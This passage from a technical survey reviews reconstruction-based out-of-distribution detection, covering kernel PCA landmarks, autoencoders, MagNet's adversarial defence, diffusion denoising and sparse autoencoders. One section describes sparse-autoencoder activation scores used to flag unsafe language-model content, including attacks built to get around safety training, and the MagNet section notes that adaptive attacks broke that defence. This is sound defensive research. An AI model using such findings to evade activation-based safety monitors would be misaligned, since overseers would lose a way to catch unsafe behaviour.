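The usual method picks landmarks at random. Fang and colleagues instead pick the 2,048 training images with the lowest energy scores, meaning the images for which the classifier has the weakest evidence. They argue that these images lie near the edge of the ID region, where random sampling would place few landmarks. Better coverage there should lower the reconstruction errors of unusual ID images, which would allow a lower threshold that catches more OOD inputs.

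| Map | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | 48.60% | 87.53% |
| Landmarks, random | 49.94% | 87.17% |
| Landmarks, strongest evidence | 58.23% | 83.79% |
| Landmarks, weakest evidence | 38.15% | 91.02% |

Random landmarks did no better than random Fourier features, so the gain comes from which images serve as landmarks. The gain was on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. On Textures, the selected landmarks gave a slightly worse FPR95 than random ones, at 13.16% against 12.38%. Landmarks with the strongest evidence gave almost the same average as the cosine kernel alone.

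Choosing landmarks also brings the logits into a score that otherwise uses only features. The map keeps only the part of a mapped feature that the landmarks can reproduce. An input unlike every landmark has kernel values near zero and maps to a point near the origin, so it doesn't get the high error that the exact Gaussian kernel would give. On the ring with a width of 0.5, evenly spaced landmarks would give distant points an error of about 0.21, below the 0.44 for ring points. Scaled features are never more than 2 apart, which limits this problem unless the kernel is narrow. Landmarks with weak evidence may help partly because OOD inputs tend to resemble them, so the map keeps more of what makes those inputs unusual. Fang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

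The gains vary by network. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, landmarks raised average AUROC from 92.86% to 94.94%, although Textures fell from 97.04% to 94.19%. On CIFAR-10, landmarks and random features were within 0.3 points of each other. On the standard ResNet-50, fusion with ReAct gave an FPR95 of 15.26% for landmarks and 17.68% for random features.

On a vision transformer, the landmark version averaged 88.92%. This was higher than nearest-neighbour distance (86.65%) but lower than Mahalanobis++ (91.28%), although *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* finds that reconstruction and residual scores mostly lead on fine-tuned transformers. Combining the two kernel detectors gave the lowest FPR95 in that comparison, 32.20%, but AUROC on Textures dropped to 78.08%.

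### Choosing the width and the number of components

Fang and colleagues control the kernel's width with *γ* = 1/(2*σ*²). They call *γ* the width, although a larger *γ* makes the kernel narrower. They found that detection got worse at both extremes. If the kernel is too narrow, the mapped training features are all nearly perpendicular, so their variance is nearly the same in every direction they span and PCA can't separate important directions from unimportant ones. If it is too wide, the reconstruction errors approach those of PCA on the scaled features.

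The landmark version was much more sensitive to the kernel width than the version with random features. The paper suggests that the width must be set more precisely when the approximation is built from a few selected images. Another reason could be that the landmark version loses inputs that resemble no landmark, a problem that gets worse as the kernel narrows.

The share of variance to keep determines the number of components, but the right share depends on the map. For the cosine kernel, Fang and colleagues recommend about 90%. On ImageNet-1K, random Fourier features worked well with a moderate share, whereas the landmark version needed more than 99%. Switching between these two maps without changing the share could lose much of the benefit. Keeping every component of an explicit map gives every input an error of zero, as in linear PCA. With the exact Gaussian kernel, keeping every component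 gives zero error only for the training points, because a new point's feature vector usually lies partly outside the span of theirs.

More random features or landmarks improved detection, at a higher cost. With 1,024 landmarks, the detector already outperformed the version with 4,096 random features.

These tests measured performance on the OOD test sets, so they don't show how to choose the width from ID data. To do that, Fang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process classifier (a probabilistic model built on the same kernel) to the labelled ID features and used its width. Compared with their manual setting, this raised the landmark version's average AUROC from 91.02% to 92.51% and lowered its FPR95 from 38.15% to 32.34%. They also tried learning the map itself, but a small autoencoder trained to reconstruct the features had an average AUROC of 82.79%, below PCA with the cosine kernel.

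## Autoencoders as detectors and reformers

Kernel PCA curves the subspace using a kernel that someone has to choose. An autoencoder learns the shape from the training data. It consists of an encoder *E*, which compresses an input *x* into a shorter code, and a decoder *D*, which rebuilds the input from the code. The two networks train together to minimise the average squared error over *N* training inputs, and the error on a new input serves as its OOD score:

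$$L = \frac1N\sum_i \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i))\rVert^2, \qquad S_{\text{AE}}(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x))\rVert.$$

The short code, or bottleneck, keeps the networks from copying every input, so they have to rely on regularities in the training data, which an OOD input may lack. Choosing the code's length involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of directions in PCA. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) consider the need to tune this length a likely reason reconstruction methods have received less attention than other approaches.

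An autoencoder can encode each point on the ring from the previous section as one number, its angle. If the decoder returns the ring point at that angle, every ring point has an error of zero. The centre has an error of 1 whatever angle the encoder assigns to it. In general, the decoder's possible outputs form a curved surface, and the score is at least the distance from the input to that surface. The surface can extend beyond the region that the training data fills, which is one reason autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

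### The linear case

Suppose the encoder and decoder are matrices *A* and *B*, the data has mean zero, and the code has *k* numbers. The reconstruction is *BAx*, and *BA* has rank at most *k*. As *σ-PCA* (2023) recounts, Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed that the squared error is smallest when *BA* projects onto the top *k* principal directions. Then *BA* = *UUᵀ*, and the autoencoder score equals the PCA residual.

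The weights are not unique, because replacing *A* with *GA* and *B* with *BG*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *G*, leaves their product unchanged. They therefore span the principal subspace but don't directly give the individual principal directions. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) gives a method for recovering those directions. A detector doesn't need them to compute the residual, which depends only on the product. It can also compute T² from the code if it uses the code's full covariance matrix.

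Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, prove that a penalty on the squared weights makes the autoencoder learn the principal directions but also shrinks the reconstruction. If the loss is the average squared error plus the sum of squared weights, the autoencoder reproduces only 90% of any displacement along a direction where the data has variance 10. A feature 300 units from the mean along that direction then has an error of 30, whereas its PCA residual is zero. Regularisation therefore makes the score slightly sensitive to displacement inside the subspace.

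Training may also fail to find the best solution. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. If the code is short, the initial weights are large, and the data does not vary in some directions, the weights can end up in those directions. The network then reconstructs every training input as the mean. Computing PCA directly avoids this risk.

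Such risks can be worth accepting because nonlinear autoencoders can learn more than linear ones. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that linear autoencoders miss completely and nonlinear ones can learn. In the same model, test loss is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has learned this direction, so the network with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out ID data may not be the best detector.

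### Pixels or features

An autoencoder trained on pixels needs no classifier, but squared pixel error is a crude measure of how much two images differ. Moving one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel but not the content, while replacing a small object in a large photograph changes few pixels. The error also depends on how difficult an image is to rebuild. When Graham and colleagues trained a pixel autoencoder on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 3.2%, which means the house numbers nearly always had a smaller error than the CIFAR-10 images.

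An autoencoder trained on a network's features compares those features with their reconstruction, and its inputs are usually much shorter than raw pixels would be. However, feature autoencoders did worse than PCA in the tests by Di Salvo and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, so their extra complexity is not clearly justified.

### MagNet

An autoencoder's output can also replace the input. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) used autoencoders for both detection and replacement to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier err. They assumed that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface and that altered ones mostly lie off it. They trained the autoencoders only on normal images, so the defence did not depend on any particular attack.

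MagNet has two kinds of detector. One rejects an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set on normal images. The other feeds both the image and its reconstruction to the classifier and measures how much the predicted probabilities differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The second detector can catch an altered image that the autoencoder reconstructs well, if the small change the autoencoder makes undoes the effect of the attack.

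When a classifier is very confident, its softmax outputs for an image and its reconstruction can be nearly identical even if the logits differ. For example, if a two-class network gives an image logits of 30 and 10 and its reconstruction logits of 22 and 12, both top probabilities exceed 0.9999. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 before the softmax changes the top probabilities to 0.88 and 0.73. MagNet used temperatures of 10 and 40 on CIFAR-10.

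If no detector rejects the image, the reformer gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original. The reconstruction should lie closer to the surface of normal images, where the classifier is more reliable. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder's hidden layers held as many numbers as the image, so compression could not stop it from simply copying its input. It learned to remove added noise, which also prevents copying.

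The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the system either rejected or classified correctly. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The Carlini attack searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, where the size of the change is its overall length (L²), the largest change to any pixel (L^∞) or the number of changed pixels (L⁰).

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
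|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini, L² | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini, L^∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini, L⁰ | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

On normal images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The detectors caught stronger attacks, which changed the image more and so increased the reconstruction error, while the reformer repaired the smaller changes made by weaker attacks. Neither worked as well at intermediate strengths, but together they still handled over 80% of the images produced by the L² attack on CIFAR-10.

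These attacks targeted the classifier alone. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini attack against the classifier and reformer together, accuracy fell to about zero. In response, they trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. Examples made for one autoencoder rarely worked on another, and accuracy rose to between 80% and 82%. This is roughly the accuracy expected by chance, because the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight and accuracy is about 92% otherwise. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports that attacks adapted to the defence later broke it.

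### Reconstruction by denoising

The length of an autoencoder's code is fixed before training. Graham and colleagues avoid having to choose it by using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. To test an image *x*, they first mix it with Gaussian noise *ε*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* increases. The model then removes the noise, and the detector compares the result with the original. The model can restore almost any image when there is little noise, but at maximum noise nothing of the input remains, so it generates a new image of the kind it was trained on. The noise level acts as an adjustable bottleneck, so one trained model can provide many different bottlenecks.

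Graham and colleagues reconstruct each image from 100 noise levels. They compare each reconstruction with the original by squared pixel error and by LPIPS, which compares the features an image classifier computes for the two images. The detector uses held-out ID images to convert these 200 measurements to z-scores, then averages them.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With a fast sampler, returning from the *j*-th noise level takes *j* steps, so the 100 reconstructions need 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 evaluations of the network. The standard sampler would need 50,500, while an ordinary autoencoder needs only one pass.

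The table gives AUROC for models trained on the first dataset of each pair and tested on the second. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Density-of-states estimation, the strongest competitor, detects unusual values of several statistics from a model that estimates likelihood. The averages, calculated from the published results, cover all seven pairs of different datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Average |
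|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 3.2% | 75.3% | 42.1% | 99.4% | 56.8% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 37.8% | 60.2% | 80.2% | 90.4% | 74.6% |
| Density of states | 96.4% | 54.6% | 84.9% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| Diffusion, 100 noise levels | 97.9% | 68.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.5% |

The full method avoided the autoencoder's worst failures but detected faces less well than the autoencoder when CIFAR-10 was ID. It also improved on the version with a single noise level, but that version used only pixel error, so the extra levels can't be credited with the whole gain. Part of it may come from LPIPS, which uses features from a separately trained classifier. In eight further pairs, the OOD images were flipped copies of the ID images. AUROC was between 50.3% and 65.1% for horizontal flips, but failing to detect these is hardly an error, because a mirrored photograph of a car still shows a car.

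Other detectors reduce the number of evaluations. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) adds noise to several copies of a satellite image and denoises each in a single step, so ten copies would need only ten evaluations. It uses low noise levels, on the grounds that satellite images share their overall structure and differ mainly in details, which diffusion models fill in last. *NODI* (2024) bases its score on the noise vector instead of a reconstructed image. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also drops reconstruction. To correct for image complexity, its score compares the part of the model's likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels with the total.

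Masked-image models hide patches of the image instead of adding noise. The network predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones, and a detector can use the prediction error as its score. The network cannot copy the hidden patches, but a plain surface is easy to fill in even if it is unfamiliar, and a detailed ID image may have several plausible completions. The fraction of the image that is hidden corresponds to the noise level. Averaging the score over many random masks requires one network evaluation per mask.

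### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually has a code longer than its input, but only a small fraction of the code's units can be active (non-zero) for any one input. Training either penalises the sum of the absolute code values or keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. This limit replaces the short code as the bottleneck. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to interpret networks, hoping that each unit corresponds to a recognisable concept.

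For image classifiers, the code can be useful for detection without the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train sparse autoencoders on several layers and discard the decoders. Their score uses the cosine between an image's code and the average code of the predicted class, averaged over the layers. With ImageNet-1K as ID data and eight OOD sets, it had an average AUROC of 92.4% on a vision transformer, compared with 89.4% for Mahalanobis and 89.3% for ViM. On a ResNet-50 it led ViM by only 0.3 points, and on the near-OOD set SSB-hard it scored 64.3%, compared with 72.5% for the largest logit. Some of the lead on the transformer comes from using several layers, which also improved the nearest-neighbour detector.

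On language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, expect unfamiliar text to produce a large reconstruction error, many active units, or both. For the activation vector *x* of one token, they combine the two signals as

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here *s* is the median error on the training data, $z_i$ is the activation of unit *i*, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that unit is active. A unit active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its activation, while one active on half of them adds nothing. The paper calls *F* an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy score computed from logits.

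One test used a small language model trained on simple stories without spelling mistakes. Adding typos to half the words raised the average score by about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text.

These averages don't show how much the reconstruction error contributes. If *s* is the median of the squared length in the numerator, the first term is about 1 for a typical training token, and nearly all of the 527.9 comes from the active units. If *s* is an average over the 512 dimensions of the activation, the first term is about 512, and most of the 527.9 comes from the error.

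In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) test reconstruction error itself as a score, though they aim to detect unsafe content. They record a language model's activation at the last token of its response and cluster the autoencoder codes of about 206,000 safe examples. For each cluster, they select a subset of units and slightly adjust the encoder and decoder. The score is the reconstruction error under the closest cluster's version of the autoencoder, similar to the residual from a separate PCA subspace for each class.

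The unsafe test data covered harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to get around safety training. The table shows averages over the five larger models tested, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters. The last column is calculated from the results for each model.

| Score | AUROC | Unsafe examples found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, single mean | 89.3% | 47.7% |
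| Gaussian mixture | 90.3% | 60.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder error | 90.9% | 61.5% |
| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 98.6% | 94.3% |

The error clearly beat the Mahalanobis distance at the 5% threshold but barely improved on a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the raw activations. The comparison leaves out the error of a single ordinary sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't show how much the clusters and adjustments contribute.

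Detecting unsafe text is a different task from detecting unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two new sources to the test and counted it as safe. AUROC for a related detector, which measures distance to the cluster centre in the latent code, then ranged from 26.5% to 75.0% across six models, because much of the harmless text also received high scores. An OOD detector should flag text from new sources, so the high scores that were errors in this test may be correct for OOD detection. Rescaling the scores within each cluster brought AUROC for the reconstruction error to between 97.6% and 99.0%, but this required labelled examples of both kinds of text, taken from 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data.

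Sparse-autoencoder error also has causes other than unfamiliar text. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2025) found that a linear function of the activation predicts more than 90% of the error's norm, and that larger autoencoders have high error on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Some ordinary contexts may therefore always get high out-of-distribution scores.

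Conversely, a change of source may do little damage to the reconstruction. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) evaluated sparse autoencoders for two language models on encyclopedia articles from outside their training mix. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions largely preserved the models' predictions, as it did on held-out text from the mix. This measure can miss errors that don't affect the predictions, so the length of the reconstruction error could still differ enough between the two sources to be useful for detection.

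Reconstruction error also depends on the autoencoder's training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), sparse autoencoders trained on a single domain explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in that domain than general-purpose ones for the same language models. A high error can therefore mean that the autoencoder was trained on little text of that kind, even if the language model was trained on plenty.

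## Why autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well

An autoencoder's training loss measures only its errors on training inputs, so nothing in it rewards a large error on other inputs. A detector based on reconstruction error therefore relies on a side effect of training, and it can fail when the autoencoder also reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, call this failure "outlier reconstruction". It can happen because the code is too long, because the decoder generalizes beyond the training data, or because an image is easy to reconstruct regardless of what it shows.

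### Codes that are too long

If the code has as many numbers as the input, the network can learn to copy the input, which makes every reconstruction error close to zero. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, tested how much the code's length matters. They trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and used the other nine digits as OOD data. Each image has 784 pixels, and the codes had 2 to 798 numbers. The table gives AUROC for reconstruction error alone and for a combined score, described below, that adds a distance between codes.

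| Code length | Trained on 1s, error | Trained on 0s, error | Trained on 0s, combined | Trained on 2s, error | Trained on 2s, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 73.8% | 93.2% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 85.4% | 97.2% | 71.5% | 87.1% |
| 512 | 99.8% | 84.8% | 77.3% | 69.1% | 66.2% |

For 0s and 2s, reconstruction error worked best as a score with short codes and mostly worked less well as the code grew. The layers before the code appear to reduce each image to 98 numbers, so lengthening the code beyond 98, to 128 or 512, would let no more information through. The detector trained on 1s worked at every code length, so a long code doesn't always ruin detection.

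A short code doesn't guarantee detection either. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, cite work by Cai and colleagues showing that a sufficiently short code prevents the network from copying its input. Yet Bouman and Heskes found unfamiliar images with very low errors even when the code had only two numbers. Yoon and colleagues show an MNIST autoencoder that reconstructs blank images and fragments of digits but fails on a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy its input.

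### Extrapolation and interpolation

Suppose the training inputs are pairs of equal numbers, from (1, 1) to (3, 3). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can average the two numbers and return the average twice, which reconstructs every training input exactly. It reconstructs (3, 1) as (2, 2), an error of 1.41, so the detector can flag that input. But it also reconstructs (100, 100) exactly, although that input is 137 units from the closest training input.

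Bouman and Heskes prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder, like PCA, reconstructs any point in the learned span with zero error, however far the point lies from the training data. This happens even when the training data is clean.

Nonlinear autoencoders can behave the same way. If the code in the example passes through a ReLU, (100, 100) is still reconstructed exactly, but (−100, −100) is reconstructed as (0, 0), which gives a large error. More generally, far enough along any ray, a network of linear layers and ReLUs acts as one fixed linear map plus a constant. The theorem of Hein and colleagues on confident classifiers relies on this property. The error stays small along the ray only if the map reproduces almost all of the displacement. If it reproduces 99%, an input 10 units beyond the data gains an error of only 0.1, while one 1,000 units beyond gains 10. A detector using this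 error would flag the more distant input but could miss the closer one.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders to compress two-dimensional points into a single number, using 100 points per cluster. With ReLUs and a single cluster, the network reconstructed points far outside the data region better than many points inside it. With two clusters, error was also low in an area between them. Sigmoid functions, which level off for large inputs, prevented most of this extrapolation but still left a strip of low error between the clusters.

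They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes into images and passed each image through the autoencoder again. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. For a network trained on 0s and 1s, an image that mixed the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the smallest error on a training image was 1.61.

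The gap between those numbers overstates the failure. A generated image lies exactly on the decoder's surface, so it lacks the fine detail of real handwriting that two latent values can't describe. Even a generated image of an ordinary 4 could therefore have a lower error than every real one. The generated images are evidence of failure because they don't look like the training digits, but the search doesn't show how often natural OOD images would have such low errors. One of the low-error regions contained slanted 1s, which a detector should accept.

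The failures also depended on the digits and on the random starting weights. Some low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend searching for unfamiliar inputs that a trained autoencoder reconstructs with low error before using it. A grid search is enough for two-dimensional codes, and they suggest gradient-based search for longer ones.

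An autoencoder can also rebuild familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. Yoon and colleagues erased the top or bottom half of MNIST digits, and an autoencoder trained on whole digits detected the altered images with an AUROC of only 52.3%. For images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another, the AUROC was 76.1%. The network could reuse the strokes and curves it had learned even when the whole image was not a digit.

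### Simple images

Some images have small reconstruction errors because they contain little detail. For example, an autoencoder that can return only the average brightness of a block of four pixels reconstructs the grey block (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) exactly. The detailed block (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7) has the same average but an error of 0.51. If the training images are all detailed, a plain image will have a smaller error than they do, even though it is unfamiliar.

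Yoon and colleagues measured this effect on 32-by-32-pixel images. The table gives AUROC for a plain autoencoder and for their remedy, the normalised autoencoder described below.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, normalised | ImageNet, plain | ImageNet, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.6% | 96.3% | 0.5% | 96.6% |
| House numbers | 17.5% | 92.0% | 10.2% | 98.5% |
| Clothing | 65.0% | 81.9% | 91.5% | 99.4% |
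| Faces | 65.5% | 88.7% | 32.5% | 94.9% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Grey images almost always had smaller reconstruction errors than the CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of reversal that Graham and colleagues found for house numbers. Flagging unusually small errors as well as large ones would detect the grey images, but not simple OOD images whose errors are in the ordinary range.

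The effect makes detection one-sided. An autoencoder that Denouden and colleagues trained only on 1s detected the other digits almost perfectly. When Yoon and colleagues trained on the other nine digits and used 1s as outliers, AUROC was 13.1%. Physicists see the same asymmetry in jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) reports that an autoencoder reconstructed simpler jet images better, and that training it on the more complex kind of jet didn't overcome the bias.

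*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports the same bias toward simple images in related models. It examines estimated density, which measures how typical an image is under a model. Several kinds of network gave simpler images higher densities, even when trained only on the most complex images or on a single one. The paper doesn't measure reconstruction error, but its results suggest that choosing more complex training images won't remove the bias.

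### Adding a distance between codes

Denouden and colleagues' remedy leaves the autoencoder unchanged and also checks whether the code is unusual. They compute the Mahalanobis distance $D_M$ from an input's code to the mean training code, and add it to the reconstruction error *ℓ*:

$$S(x) = \frac{D_M(E(x))}{s_D} + \frac{\ell(x)}{s_\ell}.$$

Here $s_D$ and $s_\ell$ are the standard deviations of the two quantities on held-out ID images, so the method needs no OOD data. Together, the two quantities serve the same purpose as T² and SPE in process monitoring. In the linear example, (100, 100) has an error of zero but a code of 100, far from the training codes of 1 to 3.

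At the code length where the plain error worked best for each digit, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The average rose only from about 92% to 93%, partly because AUROC for 5s fell from 92.0% to 80.2%. The combined score helps more when the code is too long. For 2s with a code of 32 numbers, it raised AUROC from 73.8% to 93.2%.

With codes of 512 numbers, the combined score did worse than the error alone on both 0s and 2s. If the layers before the code pass on only 98 numbers, the longer codes may barely vary in most directions, and the Mahalanobis distance then divides by variances close to zero. Like T², the distance can also fail to flag a code that lies between two clusters. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their own experiments that distances and densities in the code space don't always work.

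### A memory of normal patterns

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, keep unusual codes from reaching the decoder at all. Their autoencoder, MemAE, learns a set of *N* typical codes $m_i$ during training. It replaces the code *z* of each input with a weighted average of them:

$$\hat z = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\cos(z,m_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,m_j)}}.$$

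It then sets small weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so only a few stored codes contribute. If the stored codes in the linear example run from 1 to 3, the decoder cannot receive a code of 100. Averaging can still produce codes between two clusters, which is one reason to keep the number of contributing codes small.

The gains over a plain autoencoder were modest. In the image tests, one class was normal and the anomalies came from the other nine. In the video tests, pedestrians were normal, while vehicles and violent movements were anomalies.

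| Data | Plain autoencoder | MemAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| UCSD-Ped2 video | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| CUHK Avenue video | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| ShanghaiTech video | 69.7% | 71.2% |

Detection on CIFAR-10 remained close to chance, so uncontrolled codes were not the main problem there. For video, the memory stores codes for small regions, so it could still combine familiar regions into an unfamiliar scene.

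MemAE's memory adds little running time, but it can make normal inputs harder to reconstruct. Yoon and colleagues raise this objection, and Bouman and Heskes describe the loss in reconstruction quality as severe. Neither group tested MemAE, so the 2025 criticism doesn't establish whether MemAE's gains have held up.

### Raising the error on the model's own samples

Yoon and colleagues change the training loss. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error as a description of a probability density:

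$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)/T}\,dx.$$

Here *T* is a constant. The density must integrate to 1, so a low error in one region leaves less probability for other regions. Training maximises the density of the training data, so each step lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on samples drawn from the model's density. If the autoencoder reconstructs grey images well, they should appear among the samples, and training then raises their error.

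When the autoencoder is linear and its code is at least as long as the input, this procedure fits a Gaussian distribution to the data. The error is then proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the blind spot disappears.

In larger networks, outliers that the autoencoder reconstructs well are hard to find. Yoon and colleagues search among codes for one whose decoded image has a low reconstruction error, then adjust that image's pixels in further small, partly random steps. With one MNIST digit held out at a time, this method averaged an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 67.7% for the plain autoencoder. Two standard sampling methods averaged 67.9% and 68.2%. One of them starts from training images and takes few steps, so it rarely reaches outliers far from those images.

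The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plain autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues chose each detector's settings by how well it recognised grey images, and those settings may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar digits. With 9s held out, the plain autoencoder scored 53.7% in the main results, but 82.5% in a separate test with a code of eight numbers. The normalised version reached 92.6% with a code of 32 numbers, but did worse than the plain one with codes of eight or fewer.

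Scoring an image still takes one pass through the network, but training is slow. After ordinary training, the method needs 50 more passes through MNIST, which take more than eight hours at 10 minutes each on one GPU. The choice of settings also depended on OOD data, though not on the test sets.

Among these repairs, normalisation has the most direct support from recent work. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) applies a variant of it to particle jets. A plain autoencoder trained on jets from known physics could detect a hypothetical kind of jet, but one trained on the hypothetical kind couldn't detect the known ones. The normalised variant reduced this bias. AUROC fell and then rose during training, so the result depends on when training stops.

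### Rebuilding features and correcting for length

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reconstructs a classifier's features instead of the image, so the autoencoder doesn't have to reproduce irrelevant pixel detail. This change alone made detection much worse, because OOD feature vectors tend to be shorter, which makes their reconstruction errors smaller. Guan and colleagues later found the same problem with the plain PCA residual. Both papers correct for it by dividing the error by the length of the feature vector.

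Zhou supports the link between length and error with an upper bound that grows with the feature's length. An upper bound can't show that short features have small errors, so the experiment is better evidence. It tested a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 against five OOD sets. The averages come from the published AUROCs.

| Version | LSUN crops | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Image, plain error | 70.0% | 86.3% |
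| Feature, plain error | 7.5% | 57.4% |
| Feature, error divided by length | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Full method | 99.0% | 98.6% |

Nearly all of the gain came from dividing by length. The full method also uses the softmax output of a separately trained layer as the code, and reconstructs the logits and the feature in turn. It multiplies the evidence from these two reconstructions by a term that uses the largest softmax probability to detect unusual codes.

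This method needs labelled data and a classifier that is very confident on ID images. To increase that confidence, Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78% to 77% for the Wide-ResNet and from 77% to 72% for a DenseNet. With the DenseNet, the method had a lower AUROC than Generalized ODIN, a classifier-based detector, in seven of ten comparisons.

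Later work supports Zhou's length correction more strongly than it supports using autoencoders on features. Mahalanobis++ (2025) and PRISM (2026) both benefit from scaling features to length 1, but neither uses an autoencoder.

### Where reconstruction error still works

Methods that use classifier features need a suitable classifier, which may not exist for an unusual sensor or measurement, whereas an autoencoder needs only examples of normal data. Gong and colleagues' plain autoencoder reached 96.2% on MNIST and 91.7% on one of the video sets without labels or pretrained features. On network connection records, where the most common type of traffic counted as normal, it had an F1 score of 93.4%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found.

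Reconstruction error also works well for detecting anomalies that disrupt a regular local pattern, because the network can't rebuild the disruption from learned patterns. This is the usual argument for using it to find defects in manufactured parts. *Deep Neural Networks Hunting Ultra-Light Dark Matter* (2025) applies the idea to time series. Series with simulated dark-matter signals had clearly larger errors than series with the same statistical properties as the training data.

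*Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) scores 6,522 spectra with ten autoencoders and flags those with large errors under several of them. Requiring agreement reduces the effect of any one network's random starting weights, which affected the failures that Bouman and Heskes found. The method still misses an anomalous spectrum that all ten networks reconstruct well. Such misses matter less when astronomers want a list of interesting objects to inspect than when a missed anomaly could cause an accident.

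Recent work still treats reconstruction error as a useful baseline, with reservations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes it among its detectors for reinforcement learning, but warns against reading it as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) argues that researchers still don't understand well enough when autoencoders can be reliable detectors.

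## Training the network to make the subspace informative

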